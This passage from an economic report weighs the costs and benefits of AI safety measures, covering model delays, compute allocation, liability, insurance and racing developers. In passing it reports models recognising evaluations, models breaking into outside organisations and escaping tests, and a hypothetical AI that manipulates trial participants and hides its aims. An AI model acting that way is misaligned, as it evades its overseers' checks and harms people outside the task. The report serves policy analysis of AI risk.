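The last row leaves out the loss of the same small percentage of income from each later model, and it assumes that customers will wait for the delayed model. A developer also has to pay for any staff and rented chips that sit idle during the delay, though Anthropic moved many of its staff to security work instead. Even so, the table shows that two honest analysts could estimate costs for the same delay that differ by a factor of eleven.

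Delaying a model can permanently lose some benefits to the public, even when it only postpones income. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later. If an AI model leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a month, and delaying the model by two weeks delays the treatment by two weeks, about 500 more people die. This is a serious loss, but its size depends on whether the model's release date determines when the treatment becomes available. Clinical trials may take years whatever the developer does, and a developer can give medical researchers early access while it withholds the model from everyone else.

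### Sales lost to a rival

If a delayed developer loses $300 million of sales to a competitor, its private loss is the profit on those sales. The social loss is much smaller, because the customers still get a model and the competitor gets the revenue. Society loses the difference in value between the model customers wanted and the one they settled for. Under premise 3, every loss counts, whoever bears it, so every gain must count too. A developer therefore can't count the whole $300 million as a social cost when it calculates a cost-benefit limit on safety.

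Developers have a stronger argument against delay than lost revenue: a less careful rival may take their customers or technical lead, and total risk may then rise. Suppose that a delay lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from the developer's own models by 0.10 percentage points but raises the chance from the rival's models by 0.04. The net benefit is then 0.06 points, and it would turn negative if the rival's increase were above 0.10. The rival's added risk therefore belongs in the cost-benefit analysis.

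The argument is also easy to abuse. Every developer can regard itself as the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, none will delay, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Each company also has a financial interest in concluding that it should not delay. And the argument ignores the possibility that a delay at one company might lower the risk at others, if Amodei is right that good practice spreads to competitors.

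A delay helps a rival less if the rival delays too, so an agreement can remove most of the competitive disadvantage. If every developer waits six weeks, nobody gains a lead from the wait. Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period would have this effect among American companies. China is a harder case, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and signal seriousness to China. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

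Lifland and Amodei agree that rivals limit what one developer or country can achieve by waiting alone. They disagree about how much safety work remains, and so about how much delay is justified, and a precise estimate of lost sales would not settle that disagreement.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Gan's paper compares two ways of improving safety by the services that customers lose under each. It models a single lab over a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the lab's computing power doubles every six months. Half of that power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which the paper assumes has a 75% probability at full speed.

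The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-\int_0^T \lambda\,dt}$$

where $F$ is the capability the lab has reached, $\dot{F}$ the speed at which it rises, $T$ the end of the period and $P$ the probability of catastrophe. The term $h$ is the risk from each month spent at a given capability, and $k$ is the risk from each step upwards. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Enough new knowledge to raise $S$ by 0.69 halves all later danger.

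A regulator wants to make $P$ as small as possible. In the main case it may cost customers at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, about 2.1 months' worth, and may delay no capability by more than a year. The extra computing power for safety can come from two places:

- **Customers.** They get less service during the takeoff period, and every new capability arrives on its original date.
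- **Capability research.** Customers keep their share, but better models arrive later. So does the end of the period, when research no longer needs its computing power and customers may be able to use it.

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous capability arrives. It also means more months of exposure at each level. With Gan's numbers the extra knowledge matters more, so a unit of safety work paid for by research removes 25% more danger than one paid for by customers. Whether it is the better bargain depends on its price in lost services. For each percentage point of computing power moved to safety, the figures are:

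| Source of the computing power | Danger removed | Services lost | Danger removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use all the power it later frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Danger here means the integral in the formula for $P$, and services are measured in index units. If customers can use the freed computing power, finishing late deprives them of a lot of services, and taking computing power from them now results in a smaller loss. If they can't, slowing research as well results in a smaller loss. Taking computing power from customers and taking it from research result in the same loss of services when customers receive 63.5% of all computing power after the takeoff period.

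That threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If capability research already takes more than 64% of a lab's computing power, slowing it is the cheaper way to free up computing power, however much customers can use. Gan concludes that Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest this applies to Anthropic, though research alone may have taken less than 64%, because the figure of at least 73% also includes free users and internal use. The threshold also rises from 63.5% to 240% if the value of each extra unit of service falls faster, which again makes slowing research cheaper in every case.

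At the 11.5% budget, taking power from customers at a constant rate raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers that probability to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger and customers lose less by waiting while the models are still weak.

These probabilities follow from illustrative assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut 75% to 40%. The 24-point fall depends on these choices. If the initial probability were 25%, the same policy would reduce it to 14%, a fall of 11 points. The main case also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

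The size of the budget is an assumption too. Gan puts no price on services or on catastrophe, so the model compares ways of paying for safety without determining how much to pay. But its results for larger budgets allow a break-even calculation. Dividing the services lost at each step by the fall in probability shows how bad the catastrophe must be, measured in months of customer services, for that step to be worth taking:

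| Share of services given up | Probability of catastrophe | Break-even size of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 9 months of services |
| 34.5% | 36% | 28 months |
| 69.1% | 30% | 105 months |

These rows use only power taken from customers. Each step adds less safety than the one before, as in the Gordon-Loeb model, so a cost-benefit limit exists here too. The limit depends on how bad a loss of human control would be. Someone who thinks such a loss would be worse than losing nine years of AI services should accept even the last step. If the starting probability is 5% instead of 75%, the first step is justified only if the catastrophe would be at least as bad as losing about 87 months of services. Counting the indirect costs in full therefore doesn't, by itself, produce a low limit on safety spending.

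### Reserving costly measures for the riskiest tasks

Gan's lab moves computing power between whole departments. A developer can also choose which tasks get the expensive protection. In Redwood Research's trade-off model, this targeting is one of the simplest ways to get more safety from a limited budget.

Suppose that a developer spends $1 billion a year on running AI agents, and that thoroughly reviewing everything they do would add 20% to that cost. The expected loss from the agents is $100 million a year, and 5% of the tasks account for 90% of that loss. Reviewing only those tasks would cost $10 million and prevent up to $90 million of expected loss. Reviewing the rest would cost another $190 million and prevent at most $10 million. The 20% overhead of full review therefore doesn't show that reviewing only the riskiest tasks, which adds 1%, is too expensive.

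Developers already target many of their safety measures. The two-stage filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses most of its computation on suspicious exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only one use of a new model.

Targeted review depends on knowing which tasks are risky. An attacker will disguise a dangerous request as a harmless one, and a model that intends harm may behave well wherever it expects a check. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which limits how well the company can assess their safety. If the developer in the example mistakes a fifth of the dangerous tasks for safe ones, the benefit of targeted review falls from $90 million to $72 million, still well above its $10 million cost.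 These mistakes also make it more worthwhile to review a random sample of the tasks classified as safe.

Some safety measures can't be applied selectively. A developer either has secured its weights against a certain kind of thief or has not, and a delay in pretraining holds back every use of the future model, including the harmless ones. A cost-benefit analysis of these measures should therefore include their full indirect cost.

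### Safety measures that add risk

Safety testing caused several of the known incidents of 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, and Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities, according to KTVU. Anthropic had run its models without their usual safeguards against hacking, since a developer can't learn what a model can do if it refuses to try. The expected harm from such tests counts against them, but it is not a strong reason to stop testing, because better-sealed test environments would remove much of the harm for far less than the tests are worth.

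Slowing down can also add risk. In Gan's model, a lab that moves computing power from capability research to safety research that produces no new knowledge makes catastrophe more likely, because it spends more months at each dangerous level of capability. A delay is therefore more useful when the developer has a plan for using the time.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that some safety measures make things worse overall. Their argument assumes that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail. By analogy, a climber who is certain to fall is better off falling early, and equipment that helps him climb higher makes his fall longer.

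The conclusion follows if failure is certain. Suppose an AI system without a particular measure is sure to fail and cause $10 billion of damage, and with the measure it fails later and causes $100 billion. The measure multiplies the expected loss by ten. But if the measure also gives the system a 95% chance of never failing, the expected loss drops to $5 billion. Ignoring its other costs, the measure in this example is worth having whenever it brings the chance of failure below 10%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne would answer that no measure is likely to be that effective against a system that keeps growing more powerful. That is a claim about how well safety research will work, and a developer would need evidence for it before giving up a measure that works today.

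The argument also applies much better to some measures than to others. A filter that makes a model look trustworthy may well encourage people to give it more power, but limiting what the model can access reduces the damage when it fails, and delaying training keeps it less powerful for longer. If a measure does make a later failure more severe, the analyst should include the increase when estimating the remaining expected loss. Adding it to the measure's indirect costs as well would count it twice.

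## Losses that fall on others and not on the developer

A company that considers only its private loss does not meet premise 3. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, further damage does not increase its private loss.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its models have a 1% chance this year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected social loss is $50 billion. The developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected private loss is $10 billion. A measure that costs $20 billion and removes the risk would pass a cost-benefit test for society, which would be $30 billion better off, but fail one for the developer, which would be $10 billion worse off.

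The company's size in this example is realistic. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion after a funding round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). That same month, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball making almost the same comparison. Ball imagines a cyberattack using an Anthropic model that does $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Because a much smaller harm would already be "lights out" for Anthropic, he sees little incentive for it to avoid the larger one. Ball makes this argument even though he has proposed limiting developers' liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed shielding developers from liability for their customers' misuse if private bodies, overseen by government, certified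 them.

Insolvency also changes which measures look worthwhile:

| Measure | Expected loss prevented for society | Expected loss prevented for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the disaster | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Cuts the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion | $30 billion | $0 |
| Removes the risk | $50 billion | $10 billion |

A developer has no financial reason to pay for a measure that makes a disaster smaller if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. It will therefore tend to neglect measures that contain a disaster, such as limits on how many outside systems a model can reach, unless they bring the damage below what the company is worth.

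### The Hand formula and the judgment-proof problem

Courts have a cost-benefit test of their own. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner has a duty to take a precaution if

$$B < P L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident without it and $L$ the size of the injury. In the example, $B$ is $20 billion and $PL$ is $50 billion, so a developer that skipped the measure would be negligent. Hand's $L$ covers the injury to other people, as premise 3 requires. But a court that ordered the developer to pay $5 trillion could collect only $1 trillion.

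In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that parties who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, do too much of the risky activity and have less reason to buy liability insurance. Lawfare makes the same point about frontier AI developers, whose victims bear any losses the developers can't pay for.

The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm however careful it was. Shavell found that negligence can lead some defendants to take proper care when they would take too little under strict liability. Suppose that another measure costs $6 billion and halves the chance of the disaster to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the measure saves the developer only $5 billion in expected payments, so the developer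 refuses it. Under negligence, a developer that buys the measure has taken due care and owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The developer therefore buys it, because doing so saves the full $10 billion in expected payments.

That advantage exists only if a court can identify the missing precaution. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask narrow questions. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. A developer that ran all the usual tests would therefore probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that its safeguards were unlikely to hold. Not building the model does not count as a precaution. A less pessimistic account, also published in Lawfare, holds that developers already have considerable exposure under negligence law, since everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people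 they foreseeably put at risk.

### Outside losses in the Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb later added outsiders' losses to their model of security spending, together with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). If $L_P$ is the firm's own loss and $L_E$ the loss to everyone else, the firm and society stop spending at different points:

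$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}L_P = 1 \quad \text{(firm)}, \qquad -\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}(L_P + L_E) = 1 \quad \text{(society)}$$

Counting outsiders' losses as well as the developer's justifies more spending. The 37% ceiling now applies to the sum of the two expected losses, so it rises by 37% of outsiders' expected losses. Breach functions that justify spending above the original ceiling also justify spending above the new one.

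The trillion-dollar developer shows the size of the gap. Suppose that spending lowers the 1% chance of disaster according to the first breach function, with $\beta$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at one per billion dollars:

| Losses counted | Best spending | Remaining chance of disaster | Spending plus remaining social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | $2.2 billion | 0.32% | $18.0 billion |
| Everyone's | $6.1 billion | 0.14% | $13.1 billion |

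By spending $3.9 billion too little, the developer leaves society $4.8 billion worse off. The right budget does not grow fivefold when the loss counted does, because each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The original model excluded catastrophic losses, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and can't serve as a budget. The 37% ceiling would also be the wrong test for the $20 billion measure in the first example. That measure costs more than 37% of the $50 billion expected loss, but it is worth buying because it removes the risk completely, which the model assumes is impossible.

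### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat developing advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which American law already imposes strict liability. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers model legislation that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) argued for the same rule that July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro argues that judges and juries would then no longer need to decipher current research to decide what reasonable care required.

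Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends a negligence standard in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, partly because it accounts better for a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. Suppose a model carries $50 billion of expected harm and brings society $100 billion of benefits, of which the developer can charge for only $30 billion. Strict liability would lead a solvent developer to withhold the model, even though society would be better off with it. Weil replies that liability starts to limit AI only when the expected harm is close to the benefits, and that customers can share the cost through higher prices. That answers the objection for the benefits customers pay for, but not for the other $70 billion.

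Strict liability also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, since the developer in the first example still can't lose more than $1 trillion. Weil proposes charging developers before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which are payments on top of the compensation a victim receives. They would apply when an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, but the incident shows that the system could easily have caused one too large for anyone to pay for.

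He describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial, fails to recruit enough participants honestly and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system deceived people in a way neither its developer nor the drug company intended, and a system with the same fault that waited longer to act on it might have hidden it until it could do far more damage. The developer would pay for the injuries and for the risk of that larger disaster.

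In the trillion-dollar example, ordinary damages leave $40 billion of expected loss uncovered each year. The punitive damages needed to close that gap depend on how often near misses happen:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Expected near misses per year | Punitive damages for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $40 billion |
| 10 | 0.1 | $400 billion |
| 2 | 0.02 | $2 trillion |

The proposal works in the first row but fails in the last, where the damages are twice the company's value. Weil accepts this limit. He reckons that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable one, but that 10 near misses would probably be too few for the damages to deter the most extreme risks.

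There are also legal obstacles. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his longer law review article, explains that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route to such damages. Courts would also have to estimate how large the catastrophe would have been. Premise 5 requires the same estimate, and nobody yet knows how to make it well.

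A further objection, raised in the discussion of that summary, is that a developer that pays heavily for near misses has a strong incentive to prevent them, but may do so without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, it could train a model to avoid small, visible lies while leaving the model's underlying aims unchanged. Weil's remedy is to award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is the right condition, but a court would need to understand the model well to apply it.

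Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability partly "perverse" because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may create evidence for a future plaintiff. Taxing risk directly would avoid lawsuits, but Weil, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that such a tax would be difficult to implement because it is hard to see how much any one action contributes to the overall risk. A court can at least trace many actual harms to a particular system.

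### Insurance and public backstops

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' capabilities become more dangerous. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to sell it an affordable policy, which would give a second, more cautious party a say in the decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that insurers would enforce minimum safety measures that competing developers would otherwise skip.

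Insurance raises the amount that victims can collect. If the developer in the example had to buy another $1 trillion of cover at a fair price, the premium would be $10 billion a year. Removing the risk would save the developer that premium as well as its own $10 billion of expected loss, so the $20 billion measure would just break even. This works only if the insurer can see that the developer took the measure and lowers the premium in response. Shavell warned that if insurers monitor poorly, insurance may lead companies to take less care, because an insured company no longer bears the loss and pays the same premium whatever it does.

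Cover on that scale does not exist. Citing a 2025 *Financial Times* report, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* puts OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at about $300 million, less than a three-thousandth of the extra cover in the example. Insurers had refused to provide comprehensive policies, and OpenAI was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. A reserve like this makes ordinary claims easier to pay, but it doesn't raise the most a company can lose, because the money already belongs to the company.

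By 2026 insurers were drafting broad exclusions for AI while also selling policies specifically for it, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Cyber insurance developed the same way. Older policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers excluded them, and a separate market developed for them. AI insurance may follow this path for ordinary losses, such as those from a model's bad advice to a customer.

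Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 warns investors that the company's insurance may not cover all its liability for misuse by third parties or for the models' own behaviour, and that some cover may not be obtainable "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the prospectus's statement that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the statement doesn't measure what insurers could pay, but it is consistent with OpenAI's difficulty in finding cover.

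Nuclear power offers a precedent for handling harms that private insurance cannot fully cover. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. The Act caps their total liability and leaves Congress to decide on further compensation. Weil thinks the model suits a government that mainly wants victims to receive money quickly. As a way of reducing risk, it has the same flaw as bankruptcy, because an operator pays nothing for damage above the cap. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so safety rules can reduce the risks that liability does not, but nobody can yet write such rules for advanced AI.

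A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the other frontier developers, rather than taxpayers, jointly liable for any catastrophe costs that the responsible developer could not pay. In the example, the developer's own expected loss would stay at $10 billion, but its rivals could owe up to $40 billion, which would give them a reason to inspect it and press for common standards. But pooling the industry's money does little to cover the largest harms. In the discussion of his summary, Weil estimated that joint liability would raise the largest compensable harm by less than a factor of ten.

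### The race between speed and safety

So far, this report has treated the developer as deciding alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

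Once enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a company is worth $1 trillion and that AGI has a 30% chance of destroying it, whoever builds AGI. Otherwise, the winner gains $300 billion. A company alone in the field would expect to lose $90 billion by building AGI, so it would not build it. If a rival is going ahead anyway, the company faces the 30% risk even if it stays out. Joining gives it an even chance of winning the prize if disaster is avoided, which adds $105 billion in expected value if its entry leaves the risk unchanged. It would still gain by joining if its entry raised the risk from 30% to 39%.

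In the model, when there are fewer firms than the critical number, giving each one more resources lowers the risk, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments might therefore combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly may lead its rivals to slow down.

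Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates the effect by placing three competing labs in the takeoff model used to compare sources of computing power. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1% instead of 75%. This payoff excludes all losses to people outside the labs, so the labs would want most of this slowdown for their own sake if they could bind one another to it.

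Each lab in Gan's model races because it wants to win the commercial prize and because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan attributes 65% of the gap in catastrophe probability to the contest for the prize, or 44% if the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Making each lab bear all the danger it creates would therefore leave much of the race in place. These shares depend on how strongly the labs respond to the prize, which Gan sets to reproduce the assumed 18-month race.

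Other models differ on whether a larger catastrophe would slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), ruin enters every racer's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, and its size deters nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Evenly matched firms may both pause when their capabilities are only a little ahead of safety, and race once they are far ahead. The difference depends on whether a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down on its own, because that gives even a selfish firm some reason to wait.

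*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages cause premature deployment, but that firms may instead wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. Premature deployment seems to describe frontier developers in 2026 better, given how much Amodei says a lead of a few months is worth.

### Reputation, staff and control

Developers have reasons for caution beyond legal damages, since a safety incident can drive away customers long before any court rules. For small incidents, the developer may even lose more than society does. If a model does $1 billion of damage and the developer then loses $20 billion of business to competitors, most of that loss is a gain for the competitors and not a loss to society. Reputation gives developers a strong motive to prevent embarrassing failures, but it adds nothing to their motive to prevent disasters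 that would bankrupt them anyway, because bankruptcy already wipes out the company's value, including the value of its reputation.

Some of the reputational damage also falls on competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer therefore has an interest in its rivals' safety, but it ignores the harm its own failures would do to them unless something makes it pay.

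The people who run a developer can also die in a disaster, and limited liability does not protect them from that. An executive who believes a model has a 1% chance of killing everyone must also believe it has at least a 1% chance of killing them, and may refuse to run it whatever the shareholders stand to gain. This motive is much weaker for smaller disasters. A pandemic that killed a million people at random would kill about one person in 8,000, so a 1% chance of causing it adds only about one in 800,000 to the executive's own risk of death. Even with extinction, a purely self-interested executive considers only their own life, or their family's, out of eight billion. An executive who thinks a rival will build the same model anyway may also believe that abstaining would make them little safer.

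Founders who care about outsiders can choose to spend more than the private limit if shareholders can't remove them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from the prospectus that a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely control the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to help govern the company in line with its mission. Zvi thinks the trust is good at governance but doesn't regard it as a safety body. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and rules out slowing down unilaterally. Anthropic announced its six-week delay after that filing, which counts against his view that it had ruled out a unilateral slowdown.

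Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company affects. This protects directors who give up profit for safety but does little to compel them to do so, because under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic also faces considerable financial pressure, because it needs revenue to meet its commitments to buy computing power, which Zvi puts at roughly $800 billion. Control by founders lets a developer count the social loss, but outsiders then depend on what those founders believe and on who succeeds them.

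### When nobody is left to sue

Human extinction would leave no plaintiff, court or insurer. Weil acknowledges that liability can't be imposed after extinction, or after a lesser catastrophe that stops the legal system from working. Liability also fails if an AI system, or whoever controls it, becomes powerful enough to ignore a judgment. A 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a $5 trillion cyberattack each cost the trillion-dollar developer's shareholders the same $10 billion in expected value.

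Punitive damages could still work before the harm occurs, but only if near misses come first. A system that hides its aims until it can achieve them may produce no near misses. For that case, Weil suggests considering requiring a regulator to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Ramakrishnan likewise calls for government institutions or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks in advance. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that limited liability assumes someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that only licensing, testing and the power to halt development can deal with harms nobody can pay for.

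Such rules, like statutory duties of care, move the calculation from the company to a public authority. If the authority sets the rules by weighing cost against benefit, it can't take the size of the loss from a balance sheet or a court award, so it has to put a value on the deaths itself.

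## Putting a money value on mass death and extinction

Governments already put a money value on deaths when they write safety rules for cars, workplaces and chemicals. Premise 4 of the cost-benefit argument, that every loss has a money price, extends this practice to disasters that could kill billions of people. The usual price comes from choices about very small risks, so it may not apply to the end of a country or a species.

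### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so their VSL is $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe their behavior, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

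The 10,000 people in the example have priced a small change in risk without knowing which of them it will save. None of them has agreed to die for $10 million. The VSL doesn't measure anyone's moral worth, and it leaves out what a family would pay to rescue a particular child. It can vary with the manner of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant.

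### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is roughly $85,000. Because the $10 million covers a remaining life of perhaps 40 years, people could pay the $100,000 over 10 to 20 years, at between 5% and 10% of income a year.

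That is the most people would pay to remove the risk completely. To find how much they should actually spend, Jones models a typical person with income $y$ who spends $x$ on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(y-x) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction from consumption now, $\delta(x)$ the probability of extinction at the end of the period, $V$ the value of the life that would follow and $\beta$ a discount for the wait. The best level of spending satisfies

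$$u'(y-x) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

This is the same cost-benefit limit as in the Gordon-Loeb model, except that the left side, the value of a dollar of consumption, rises as people have less left to consume.

Jones's main case rests on these assumptions:

- Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar removes less.
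- A remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by consumption of about $56,000 a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
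| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

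Better safety techniques don't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best level of spending falls, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk. The best level also falls if the same spending would remove only 20%, because each dollar then reduces the risk so little.

If spending is ineffective enough, the right amount is zero. In Jones's approximation, any spending is worthwhile only if

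$$\xi\, T\, W > 1$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, $T$ the number of years until the risk arrives, and $W$ the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case, $W$ is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be nothing. An initial risk of 0.1% would also bring it below 1.

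Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

The 8.1% is less solid than it may seem from the number of simulations. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety spending removes, so Jones assumed that the removable share was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and made nearly the same assumption about the effect of spending a year's GDP. Someone who thinks most safety spending achieves little would choose lower values and get many more runs with a result of zero. Jones also compares his results with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP as they faced a mortality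 risk of roughly 0.3%, but he concedes there is little reason to think this response was the right size.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley, whose chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), ask whether a particular package of measures passes an ordinary government cost-benefit test. The package covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their calculation for the United States runs as follows:

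1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
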